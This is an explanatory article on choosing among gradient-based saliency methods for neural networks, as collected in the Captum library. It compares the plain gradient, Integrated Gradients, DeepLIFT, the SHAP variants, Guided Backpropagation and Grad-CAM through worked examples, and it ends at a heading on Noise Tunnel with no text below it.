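# Noise Tunnel and the choice among gradient-based saliency methods

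## Saliency maps and why there are so many ways to make them

In machine learning, a saliency map is a set of scores meant to show how much each feature of an input matters to a model's output for that input. The score a method gives a feature is called its attribution. In a photograph the features are the pixels, and people usually view the map as a heatmap. (Vision scientists also use the term for maps of where human eyes come to rest.)

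Many algorithms make such maps for neural networks, and a large family of them works from gradients, the derivatives that neural-network software already computes during training. Captum, an open-source library for the PyTorch framework, collects most of the well-known ones. It also contains Noise Tunnel, a wrapper that runs another algorithm on several noisy copies of an input and combines the results. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) describes a common programming interface for all of these algorithms, so a user can swap one for another with very little code. Choosing among them is harder, because two methods can give noticeably different maps for the same image and prediction, and the field has no accepted rule for deciding between them.

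### From a class score to a heatmap

An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a number, called the class score, for each class it can recognise. Its answer is the class with the highest score. Many networks also convert the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the raw scores in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. When describing a companion technique that synthesises a picture typical of a class, they explained that the probability of "gazelle" can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and they wanted to concentrate on the gazelle.

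Suppose brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the gazelle score from 12.000 to 12.002. The score rose by 0.2 per unit of change in the pixel. As the change shrinks toward zero, this ratio approaches the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the pixels. A large derivative means that a tiny change to the pixel would move the score a lot, and the sign shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

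Simonyan and colleagues justified reading these numbers as importance by starting from a linear model. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would tell you how much the pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like linear overall, but in the close neighbourhood of a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

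Here $S_c$ is the score for class $c$, and the weights $w$ are the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so $w$ holds 150,528 numbers. The network delivers all of them in a single backward pass, the same operation that training uses, which makes the method very cheap. To get one score per pixel, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the signs and took the largest of the three colour values:

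$$M_{ij} = \max_k |w_{ijk}|$$

where $i$ and $j$ give the pixel's position and $k$ its colour channel. Paint the large values bright and the small ones dark, and the result is a heatmap.

The maps carried information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to seed a colour-based segmentation, drew a box around the resulting shape, and entered the boxes in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. Their error rate was 46.4 percent. The winning system, which was trained for localisation, had an error rate of 29.9 percent, but theirs was trained without boxes and still beat their fully supervised entry from the year before, which had an error rate of 50.0 percent. This is decent evidence that gradients tend to be large on or near the object. It is weaker evidence that the bright pixels are the ones the network relied on, since the segmentation step also helped locate the object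 and a network can use the background too.

### How one method became many

Gradients were used as explanations before anyone applied them to deep image networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed using the gradient of a class probability to explain any single decision by a classifier. In their most convincing case, from drug discovery, they trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA. Each compound was described by counts of 142 molecular fragments. They then computed gradients for another 4,512 compounds and ranked the fragments by average gradient. Nine of the ten fragments that chemists already knew to cause mutations ranked near the top, and five fragments known to have the opposite effect had an average rank of 138 out of 142. Explanations of photograph classifiers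 are harder to check, because nobody has a similar list of the pixels that identify, for example, a gazelle.

Baehrens and colleagues also acknowledged that where the model's probability is flat, the gradient is zero and the method provides no meaningful explanation. Later authors call this problem saturation, where a feature matters to the output but a small change in it has no effect. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a two-input network whose output rises as the sum of the inputs goes from 0 to 1, then stays constant. When both inputs are 1, a small change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero, even though the output would be 0 without the two inputs. Switching off just one input also leaves the output unchanged, so methods that cover up one part of an input at a time miss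 the effect too. A photograph of an animal with two distinctive markings would pose the same problem if either marking were enough for the classifier to identify the animal.

The other complaint was that raw gradient maps look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, show a gazelle whose map has bright dots scattered well away from the animal, and they call the match with regions a person would pick out "rough at best". They leave open whether those stray pixels really are central to the network's decision, which would make the map accurate, or whether the raw gradient is a poor measure of importance. Nobody can tell from the map alone, but most later work took the second view.

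One group of fixes changes the backward pass. Deconvolution, which slightly predates the Simonyan paper and turned out to be nearly the same calculation, discards negative signals as they travel back through the network's ReLUs (units that pass positive values and turn negative ones into zero). Guided Backpropagation does this too, and also blocks the signal wherever the ReLU output zero on the forward pass. The resulting maps are much crisper, but Shrikumar and colleagues point out that both methods can miss evidence *against* a class. Grad-CAM works at a late layer of the network instead of at individual pixels. The grid there is coarser, but each cell carries more information about the class, and the resulting map shows a soft blob instead of speckle. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this map by the Guided Backpropagation map to restore fine detail.

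Another group of methods addresses saturation. Input times Gradient multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT compare the input with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image, so they can detect a feature whose effect has levelled off. GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP do this with many baselines and average the results to approximate a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a payoff among players. SmoothGrad aims to reduce the speckle by averaging maps over noisy copies of the image. Simonyan and colleagues had already averaged ten maps per image, made from cropped and mirrored versions.

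None of these fixes settled the matter, partly because their inventors criticized one another's methods. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients and objected that DeepLIFT can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues, presenting DeepLIFT at the same conference, objected that Integrated Gradients takes more computation and can still be highly misleading. Researchers even disagree about which method fixes which problem. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) write that Input times Gradient can address saturation, but Shrikumar and colleagues say it does not. Shrikumar and colleagues are clearly right about the two-input example, because the gradient there is zero and multiplying it by the input still gives zero.

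The old methods also remained in use. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the plain gradient first, notes that its maps tend to be noisy, and then covers Grad-CAM. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends keeping the plain gradient as a baseline for newer methods.

### Thirty-six options before any setting

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives a fair idea of what a user now faces. It covers nine gradient-type methods that score the features of an input:

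- Saliency, which is Captum's name for the plain gradient
- Input times Gradient
- Integrated Gradients
- DeepLIFT
- DeepLIFT SHAP
- GradientSHAP
- Guided Backpropagation
- Deconvolution
- Guided Grad-CAM

The user can run each of these nine methods alone, as a base method, or wrap it in Noise Tunnel. Noise Tunnel combines the noisy maps by taking their mean (SmoothGrad), the mean of their squares (SmoothGrad-Squared) or their variance (VarGrad). With four ways to run each of the nine methods, there are 36 options. This count excludes methods that cover up or shuffle parts of the input. It also excludes Grad-CAM on its own, which Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* lists among methods that score a hidden layer.

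It also leaves out the settings. Noise Tunnel needs a noise level and a number of copies, and four of the nine methods need at least one baseline. Trying three noise levels turns the 27 averaged options into 81.

The choice of method can affect the scores even on a tiny problem. *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, Captum's page on the Python Package Index, runs several methods on a toy network with three inputs. For one example, Integrated Gradients gives the three features scores of 0, −0.22 and −5.20, while GradientSHAP gives −0.39, −0.28 and −4.69. Both give the third feature by far the largest score in magnitude, but Integrated Gradients ranks the second feature above the first, and GradientSHAP ranks the first above the second. GradientSHAP drew only four random samples, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

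### Why looking at the map does not settle it

Running two saliency methods on the same image usually won't show which is right, because there is no known correct answer to compare them with. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* that an image has thousands of unknown attributions but the network supplies only one prediction, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. Requiring the scores to add up to the prediction barely narrows the possibilities. If two features together produce a score of 10, attributions of 5 and 5 meet the requirement, but so do 10 and 0.

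A person's idea of where a saliency map *should* light up is a poor substitute for ground truth. Sundararajan and colleagues considered grading maps by how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but recognized that the network may also use what lies outside the box. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, some of the attribution falls on the leaf, which may well have helped the network. When a map highlights something odd, the method may be flawed, or it may be accurate and the model odd. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated the two, so they argued for their method from axioms instead. Smilkov and colleagues, lacking ground truth, judged their maps by eye.

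Judging a saliency map by eye can be misleading. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines and has no access to the network or its training data. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output, so a crisp outline of a bird does not prove that the map has anything to do with the model that recognised the bird. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that brain lesions often stand out from the surrounding tissue in a scan, so a method that highlights anything visually striking would mark the lesion and appear correct for the wrong reason. Users want faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the model computes. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, takes it as established that visual inspection cannot show faithfulness.

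Adebayo and colleagues complained in 2018 of a "paucity of principled guidelines" for choosing among the competing methods. More tests exist now, but there is still no agreed way to use their results to choose a method.

### Who uses the maps, and what they have to decide

Captum's developers name model developers and interpretability researchers as their main audience, followed by engineers who run trained models in products. Debugging is the most direct use. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) used gradient maps to find which regions of which *training* images had shaped a given prediction. This exposed harmful training examples behind misclassifications, and cases where a network had learned to rely on a patch in the image as a shortcut. They smoothed the maps with SmoothGrad, using 50 noisy copies, partly to make them more visually appealing. That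 is a common reason for choosing SmoothGrad, though it is slightly at odds with their own warning that saliency maps can mislead.

Medical imaging is the other active area. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies four attribution methods to networks that look for malaria parasites in blood cells. Integrated Gradients and SHAP gave fine, pixel-level maps, while Grad-CAM and a related method gave broad regions. The study also mapped where pairs of methods differed. The stakes are higher here than in debugging, because a doctor may take the bright region as a reason to believe the diagnosis. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a chest X-ray benchmark on which all seven saliency methods did significantly worse than radiologists. Auditing is a third possible use. Adebayo and colleagues mention that explanations could help satisfy regulators and reveal bias, but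 don't report that they do.

Anyone relying on a saliency map in one of these settings has several decisions to make. The first is which base method to use, since finding what would change the score and finding what produced it call for different methods. The user then decides whether to average over noisy copies of the input, and in which of the three ways, before choosing the noise level, the number of copies and the display colours. After making several maps, the user can measure how much they differ. The user can also test whether each map changes when random values replace the model's weights or training labels, and whether removing the highlighted pixels affects the model's output. If several maps pass both tests but still conflict, the user has to decide how much to trust any of them.

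## Choosing a base method by the question it answers

Two saliency maps can disagree because they measure different things. One may measure sensitivity, which is how much a small change to a feature would change the score, while the other measures contribution, which is how much of the score is due to that feature. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call these local and global attributions, respectively. They illustrate the difference with a made-up forecast of someone's capital in ten years, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments, here 100,000 and 1,000 dollars. An extra dollar in $x_2$ adds 10 dollars to the forecast, compared with 1.05 for $x_1$, so $x_2$ ranks first for sensitivity. But $x_1$ ranks first for contribution because it accounts for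 105,000 of the forecast 115,000 dollars.

The order reverses even though this model is just a weighted sum. Both rankings are correct. Someone with new money to invest needs the sensitivities, and someone explaining where the 115,000 dollars came from needs the contributions. A contribution is also measured against a point of comparison. Here, $x_1$ adds 105,000 dollars compared with investing nothing in it. For a neural network, that point is the baseline, and the choice is often much less obvious than zero dollars.

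### A function small enough to work by hand

Most of the differences between methods show up in a function of two features:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

The $x_1$ term is an example of saturation from Sundararajan and colleagues. It rises with slope 1 until $x_1$ reaches 1, then stays flat. The $x_2$ term is a straight line with slope 0.5.

At the input (2, 1), the ReLU receives 1 − 2 = −1 and outputs 0, so $f(2,1) = 1 - 0 + 0.5 = 1.5$. At (0, 0) the ReLU outputs 1, so $f(0,0) = 1 - 1 + 0 = 0$. Moving $x_1$ from 0 to 2 adds 1 to the output and moving $x_2$ from 0 to 1 adds 0.5, whichever move comes first. Compared with (0, 0), the correct contributions are therefore 1 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, whereas the correct contributions for a photograph's pixels aren't known.

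### Plain gradient and Input times Gradient

The plain gradient gives each feature the score $\partial f/\partial x_i$. At (2, 1) the ReLU's input is negative, so a small change in $x_1$ has no effect and the derivative for $x_1$ is 0. The derivative for $x_2$ is 0.5, so $x_2$ ranks first.

This answer is exactly right about sensitivity, so it suits someone looking for a small change that would fool a classifier, but it is wrong about contribution because $x_1$ supplied two thirds of the output. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey mostly about the insides of networks, warns that gradient explanations are only as valid as the local linear approximation behind them and cannot directly provide causal explanations. In the example, the approximation holds for $x_1$ until $x_1$ drops to 1, and averaging over noisy copies would help only if the noise pushed $x_1$ below 1 in some of them. The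 plain gradient takes one forward and one backward pass, and no other method needs less computation.

Input times Gradient multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

In the investment example, multiplying each input by its gradient gives 105,000 and 10,000 dollars, the correct contributions. This takes no more computation than the gradient. For a linear model, the product is exactly what a feature adds compared with a value of zero. For any other model, the method assumes that the slope at the input holds all the way from zero. At (2, 1), $x_1$ again scores 2 × 0 = 0, and $x_2$ scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

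The same assumption can also produce a score that is far too large. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of ReLU($x$ − 10), which outputs 0 until $x$ exceeds 10. At $x$ = 9.99, the output and the score are both 0. At $x$ = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but the slope is now 1, so Input times Gradient gives $x$ a score of 10.01. A tiny change in a pixel can therefore make its score jump. The score exceeds the output by 10 because it leaves out the unit's bias (the constant −10 added to its input), which doesn't appear on a saliency map.

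Another problem with images is that the multiplication makes the picture itself show up in the map. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, describes the multiplication as a "model-independent filter" that may make maps less noisy. Ancona and colleagues add that nobody knows how much of the extra sharpness comes from the sharpness of the original photograph. A user who prefers these maps because they look cleaner may therefore be responding to the photograph itself.

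### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves from the baseline to the input. For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), that point is $(2\alpha, \alpha)$.

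- For $x_1$, the slope is 1 while $\alpha$ is below 0.5, because $x_1$ is then below 1. After that the slope is 0. The average slope is 0.5 and $x_1$ has moved by 2, so its attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.
- For $x_2$, the slope is 0.5 the whole way and $x_2$ has moved by 1, so its attribution is 0.5.

The result is (1, 0.5), and now $x_1$ ranks first. These are the contributions worked out by hand above.

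The two attributions add up to 1.5, which is the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

The completeness of Integrated Gradients follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up the slopes along a path gives the total change. Sundararajan and colleagues think completeness matters most where people use the output as a number, for example when a model estimates an insurance premium, and less where only the top label counts.

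Completeness also lets the user check the arithmetic. Software can't compute the integral exactly for a large network, so it averages the gradient at evenly spaced points. With 5 points in the example (at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1), two fall where the slope is 1. The attribution of $x_1$ is then 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 and the total is 1.3, which is 13 percent too low. With 25 points, twelve fall there, $x_1$ gets 0.96, and the total of 1.46 is less than 3 percent too low. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, and they advise adding steps if it isn't close enough. Their translation model needed 100 to 1,000 steps. Each step requires a forward and a backward pass, so a map with 50 steps takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

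Attributions can add up to the correct total without dividing it sensibly among the features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0), $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two along the straight line, so Integrated Gradients gives it the whole output of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. But the output would have been 0 if $x_2$ had stayed at 0. Shapley values, the game theory rule that SHAP methods approximate, average over both orders of switching the features on and give each feature 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues regard the one-sided answer as misleading, while Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Both answers satisfy completeness, so the choice depends on whether the user wants to credit only the feature that limited the output or both of the features it needed.

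The main case for Integrated Gradients comes from axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet. One axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity, requires that if an input and a baseline differ in a single feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a nonzero score. The name is confusing because the axiom is about a feature's contribution, and the plain gradient fails it. They also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its type to treat interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it provides four new sets of axioms that do single out Integrated Gradients within a class of baseline methods. One set combines completeness, linearity (the attributions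 for a weighted sum of two models are the weighted sum of their attributions), a rule that a feature the model ignores gets zero, and symmetric-monotonicity. This is a much better argument than most saliency methods have, but the user still has to choose the baseline.

### What the baseline decides

If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the line to (2, 1) keeps $x_1$ at 2 throughout, so $x_1 - x'_1 = 0$ and its attribution is 0 whatever the slope. The attribution of $x_2$ is still 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Completeness holds again, because $f(2,0) = 1$ and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The attributions are now (0, 0.5), so the order has flipped back even though the model, input and method are the same. If the baseline for $x_2$ stays at 0, $x_1$ ranks first only when its baseline is below 0.5.

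Both results are correct. Suppose $f$ is a medical risk score and nearly all patients have $x_1$ = 2. A doctor who wants to know what sets this patient apart should use the baseline (2, 0), and will learn that it is $x_2$, while one who wants to know why the score is above zero should use (0, 0). A good general way to choose a baseline is to ask, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggest, "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

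The usual baseline for photographs is a black image. Sundararajan and colleagues give two reasons: its score is close to zero, so the attributions add up to roughly the photograph's own score, and it contains no objects. A near-zero score isn't enough by itself, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" became zero, and a map made with that baseline could pick up features of the altered microscope. They acknowledge that an image of random noise would also contain no objects, and say that black may give cleaner pictures of edges, though this has no bearing on whether the attributions are right. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) calls baseline selection an open research question and the black image a heuristic. Ancona and colleagues call a zero baseline "reasonable, although arbitrary".

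With a black baseline, $x_i - x'_i = 0$ for a black pixel, so its attribution is zero however large the gradients are. If a network recognises a panda partly by its black patches, the map gives the blackest pixels in them no score. A white baseline has the same effect on white pixels. Averaging the two maps prevents any pixel from getting zero merely because of its colour, though the result is then an average over two comparisons. Ancona and colleagues explain that the problem arises because the baseline has to be a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a pixel that happens to be black from one that stands for missing information.

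An all-zero baseline is also not always black, because many networks take rescaled pixel values. Ancona and colleagues rescaled images of handwritten digits so that the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, which makes an all-zero image a uniform mid-grey. One of their Integrated Gradients maps gives high scores to the empty middle of a handwritten zero. With a baseline of −1, those background pixels would have scored exactly 0. A user who wants a black baseline has to pass the value that represents black on the model's input scale.

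The choice of baseline can be easier to defend for data other than photographs. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters as the baseline, and also tried shuffling each sequence several times and averaging the results. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues replaced each word's vector with zeros. No real word has that vector, but training tends to give unimportant words vectors close to zero.

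### DeepLIFT, and when the methods agree

DeepLIFT also measures contribution against a baseline but avoids the many steps. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, and records what each unit receives and outputs both times. On the backward pass it replaces the slope of each nonlinearity $\sigma$ (such as a ReLU) with the ratio of the two changes:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial^{g} f}{\partial x_i}, \qquad g = \frac{\sigma(z) - \sigma(z')}{z - z'}$$

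Here $z$ and $z'$ are what the unit receives for the input and for the baseline, and $\partial^g$ is the ordinary chain rule with $g$ in place of the slope. Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. They also propose RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative changes separately and gives each feature an equal share in the $\min$ example, but Captum supports only Rescale.

In the worked function, with the baseline (0, 0), the ReLU's input goes from 1 to −1 and its output goes from 1 to 0. The ratio of output change to input change is −1/−2 = 0.5. Minus signs precede both $x_1$ inside the ReLU and the ReLU itself, so the full multiplier is (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Since $x_1$ has moved by 2, its attribution is 1, and $x_2$ gets 0.5 as before. The answer matches Integrated Gradients and requires only one backward pass and an extra forward pass for the baseline.

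Ancona and colleagues found that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated very highly on most tasks, which makes DeepLIFT a good substitute that needs less compute. The exception was a network that multiplies signals together, as the gates in an LSTM (a network for sequences) do. DeepLIFT also loses completeness in such networks, and Ancona and colleagues advise against using its Rescale version there. Captum's version of DeepLIFT handles only a small set of nonlinearities, so an unusual one needs extra code.

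Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate their objection that DeepLIFT can treat equivalent networks differently with this pair:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

Two networks can have the same output for every input and still get different attributions. For one such pair at (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for one network and (2, −1) for the other, while Integrated Gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Someone debugging one particular network may care how it arrives at its output, but the difference is harder to justify when comparing maps across models.

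Sometimes the choice makes no difference. Ancona and colleagues prove that for a network with no biases and only ReLU nonlinearities, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule and a zero baseline equals Input times Gradient. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline also gives the same result, because scaling the input of such a network up or down leaves every ReLU in the same on or off state, so the gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input. The equality fails for the worked function because of its constants. Without them, the function is $-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) + 0.5x_2$, and all three methods give (0, 0.5) at (2, 1), which sums to the output of 0.5.

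Most trained networks have biases, so the methods rarely agree exactly, but they can come close. When Shrikumar and colleagues tested methods on handwritten digits by erasing high-scoring pixels, Integrated Gradients did about as well as Input times Gradient, and they concluded that saturation is probably uncommon on such images. Computing both on a few dozen inputs is worthwhile before running Integrated Gradients on a whole dataset.

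### GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT SHAP

When no single baseline is convincing, a user can supply a set of them. GradientSHAP draws a baseline $x'$ at random from the set, adds Gaussian noise to the input to get $\tilde{x}$, picks a random point between the two, and multiplies the gradient there by the difference between input and baseline. The attribution is the average over many draws:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(\tilde{x} - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \alpha \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

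GradientSHAP estimates how much a feature contributes compared with a range of inputs, such as typical ones from the dataset. With the noise at zero and (0, 0) as the only baseline, the average in the worked example is (1, 0.5), the same as Integrated Gradients. If half of the draws use (0, 0) and half use (2, 0), the average is (0.5, 0.5), so the two features tie.

Those are long-run averages, and individual draws are much rougher. From the baseline (0, 0), each draw gives $x_1$ a score of either 2 or 0, depending on whether the random point lands before or after the function flattens. With four draws, there is a 5 in 16 chance that $x_1$ does not score higher than $x_2$. Each draw requires one forward and one backward pass, so it is tempting to use few.

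DeepLIFT SHAP computes a DeepLIFT map for every baseline and averages them, which avoids GradientSHAP's random points but multiplies the computation by the number of baselines. According to Captum, both methods approximate SHAP values only if the features are independent. GradientSHAP also needs the model to be linear between baseline and input, while DeepLIFT SHAP works with a linearised version of the network. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, so the game-theory justification is weak for images, but the results are still usable as averages over several baselines.

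### Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation

These two methods follow the ordinary backward pass except at the ReLUs. Each ReLU receives a signal from the layer above, which in an ordinary backward pass is the derivative of the score with respect to the ReLU's output. The methods differ in when they let it through:

| Signal from above | ReLU's input on the forward pass | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
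|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Positive | Negative | Blocked | Passes | Blocked |
| Negative | Positive | Passes | Blocked | Blocked |
| Negative | Negative | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

If $R$ is the signal from the layer above and $z$ is the ReLU's input, the plain gradient passes on $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(z > 0)$, Deconvolution passes on $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(R > 0)$, and Guided Backpropagation passes on $R \cdot \mathbf{1}(z > 0)\,\mathbf{1}(R > 0)$. Here $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition in parentheses holds and 0 if not.

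When $x_1$ is 0.5 in the worked function, the ReLU receives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and is active. The output falls by 1 for each unit the ReLU's output rises, so the signal coming back to the ReLU is −1. The plain gradient passes this signal through and multiplies it by −1, because $1 - x_1$ falls as $x_1$ rises. The result is (−1) × (−1) = 1, the true derivative. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution both discard the signal because it is negative, so they give $x_1$ zero for every input. The input $x_2$ doesn't pass through a ReLU, so it keeps its 0.5.

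The example shows that both methods can hide evidence for a class, as well as the evidence against it that people often mention. Raising $x_1$ raises the output by switching off a unit that holds it down, and neither method shows this effect. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of Guided Backpropagation, states that a pixel stands out only if some path connects it to the output along which every ReLU is active and every derivative is positive. So the method answers the question of which pixels support the output through at least one such path.

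Deconvolution's original purpose helps explain its odd rule. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, designed their version to show what pattern in an image had activated a particular unit in the network. Their method runs the layers in reverse, undoing the pooling (which kept only the largest value in each small area), then removing negative values, then applying the filters backwards. It removes negative values because a ReLU never outputs any, so a valid reconstruction of its output shouldn't contain any. This reasoning is sensible for reconstructing patterns, but it doesn't apply to measuring how much a pixel contributes to a score.

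Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced Guided Backpropagation because Deconvolution failed to produce recognisable images from the upper layers of a network without pooling. They state that neither method computes a true gradient, and both take the same amount of compute as the plain gradient. Guided Backpropagation's images are much sharper, but sharpness is a poor reason to trust them as explanations. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, show a photograph of a cat and a dog where the Guided Backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. The method's maps also change too little when random values replace the weights in the upper layers.

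### Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM answers a coarser question: which regions of the image favour this class? It works on a convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern appears. The method first gives feature map $A^k$ a weight, which is the average derivative of the class score $y^c$ over the map's $Z$ cells. It then adds up the weighted maps and drops negative totals:

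$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The worked function has no feature maps, so this example uses a single cell where two maps have values of 3 and 2 and weights of 0.5 and −1. The weighted sum is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, which the ReLU changes to 0. If the second map's value had been 0, the cell would have scored 1.5. Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative totals because they want only regions that support the class. They report that without this step, the maps sometimes spread to other objects and locate the target less well.

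Grad-CAM multiplies a gradient by an activation, so it is related to Input times Gradient, but computed inside the network with an implicit baseline of zero. If the network's class score is a weighted sum of the averages of its feature maps, the cells of the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU add up exactly to that score, excluding any bias. In other networks, the weights describe only the local gradient of the layers above the feature maps, so saturation in those layers can still hide a region that mattered.

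Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested localisation on the ImageNet validation set. On the same off-the-shelf VGG-16 network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps had an error rate of 56.5 percent for the top prediction, against 61.1 percent for the plain gradient. However, Grad-CAM maps have low resolution. In VGG-16 the map is 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 pixel block of a 224 by 224 image.

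The user also has to choose the layer. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes the last convolutional layer as the conventional choice, since people expect it to offer the best compromise between semantic and spatial information. Some evidence supports this convention. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a ResNet, maps computed at earlier layers were much worse at telling classes apart.

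Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the Guided Backpropagation map. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to highlight the stripes that make a cat a *tiger* cat without also highlighting a dog in the same image, and the product does this. However, a pixel's score no longer measures a derivative or a share of the output, and the product misses any pixel that Guided Backpropagation misses. The method is useful for pointing at details inside a region, but its exact scores are weak evidence.

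### Which output to explain, and which method to start with

With all of these methods, the user also has to choose a number to explain, and a probability can be a bad choice. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a probability computed from $x_1 + x_2$ by a sigmoid, a function that levels off at 1. At a baseline of zero, the probability is 0.5. An input of (50, 0) raises it to almost 1, and $x_1$ gets the whole increase of 0.5. An input of (100, 100) also raises it to almost 1, but $x_1$ shares the increase equally with $x_2$ and gets only 0.25, although its value has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the score before the sigmoid. To find out why a network chose one class over another, the user can explain the difference between the two class scores.

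The table starts from the question and separates what has an argument behind it from what people mostly do out of habit.

| Question | Candidate methods | Rests on argument | Rests on convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would a small change to this feature do? | Plain gradient | The derivative is the answer by definition | Dropping the sign; taking the largest of the three colour values |
| How much did this feature add, compared with one baseline? | Integrated Gradients; DeepLIFT as a cheaper approximation | Completeness; for Integrated Gradients, also the axioms | A black or all-zero baseline |
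| How much did it add, compared with a range of inputs? | GradientSHAP; DeepLIFT SHAP | Averaging avoids depending on one baseline | Which baselines to include; the link to Shapley values when features are correlated |
| How much did it add, in a model that is close to linear? | Input times Gradient | Exact for linear models; equals Integrated Gradients from zero in ReLU networks without biases | Treating zero as "absent" |
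| Which region favours this class? | Grad-CAM | Exact, before its ReLU, when the score is a weighted sum of averaged feature maps | Using the last convolutional layer, with only partial evidence |
| Which pattern excited this unit? | Guided Backpropagation; Deconvolution | ReLU outputs are never negative, so their reconstructions shouldn't be either | Reading the result as an explanation of a class score |
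| Which details stand out inside the favoured region? | Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM separates the classes and Guided Backpropagation supplies the detail | Multiplying the two maps and treating the product as importance |

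## How Noise Tunnel averages over noisy copies of the input

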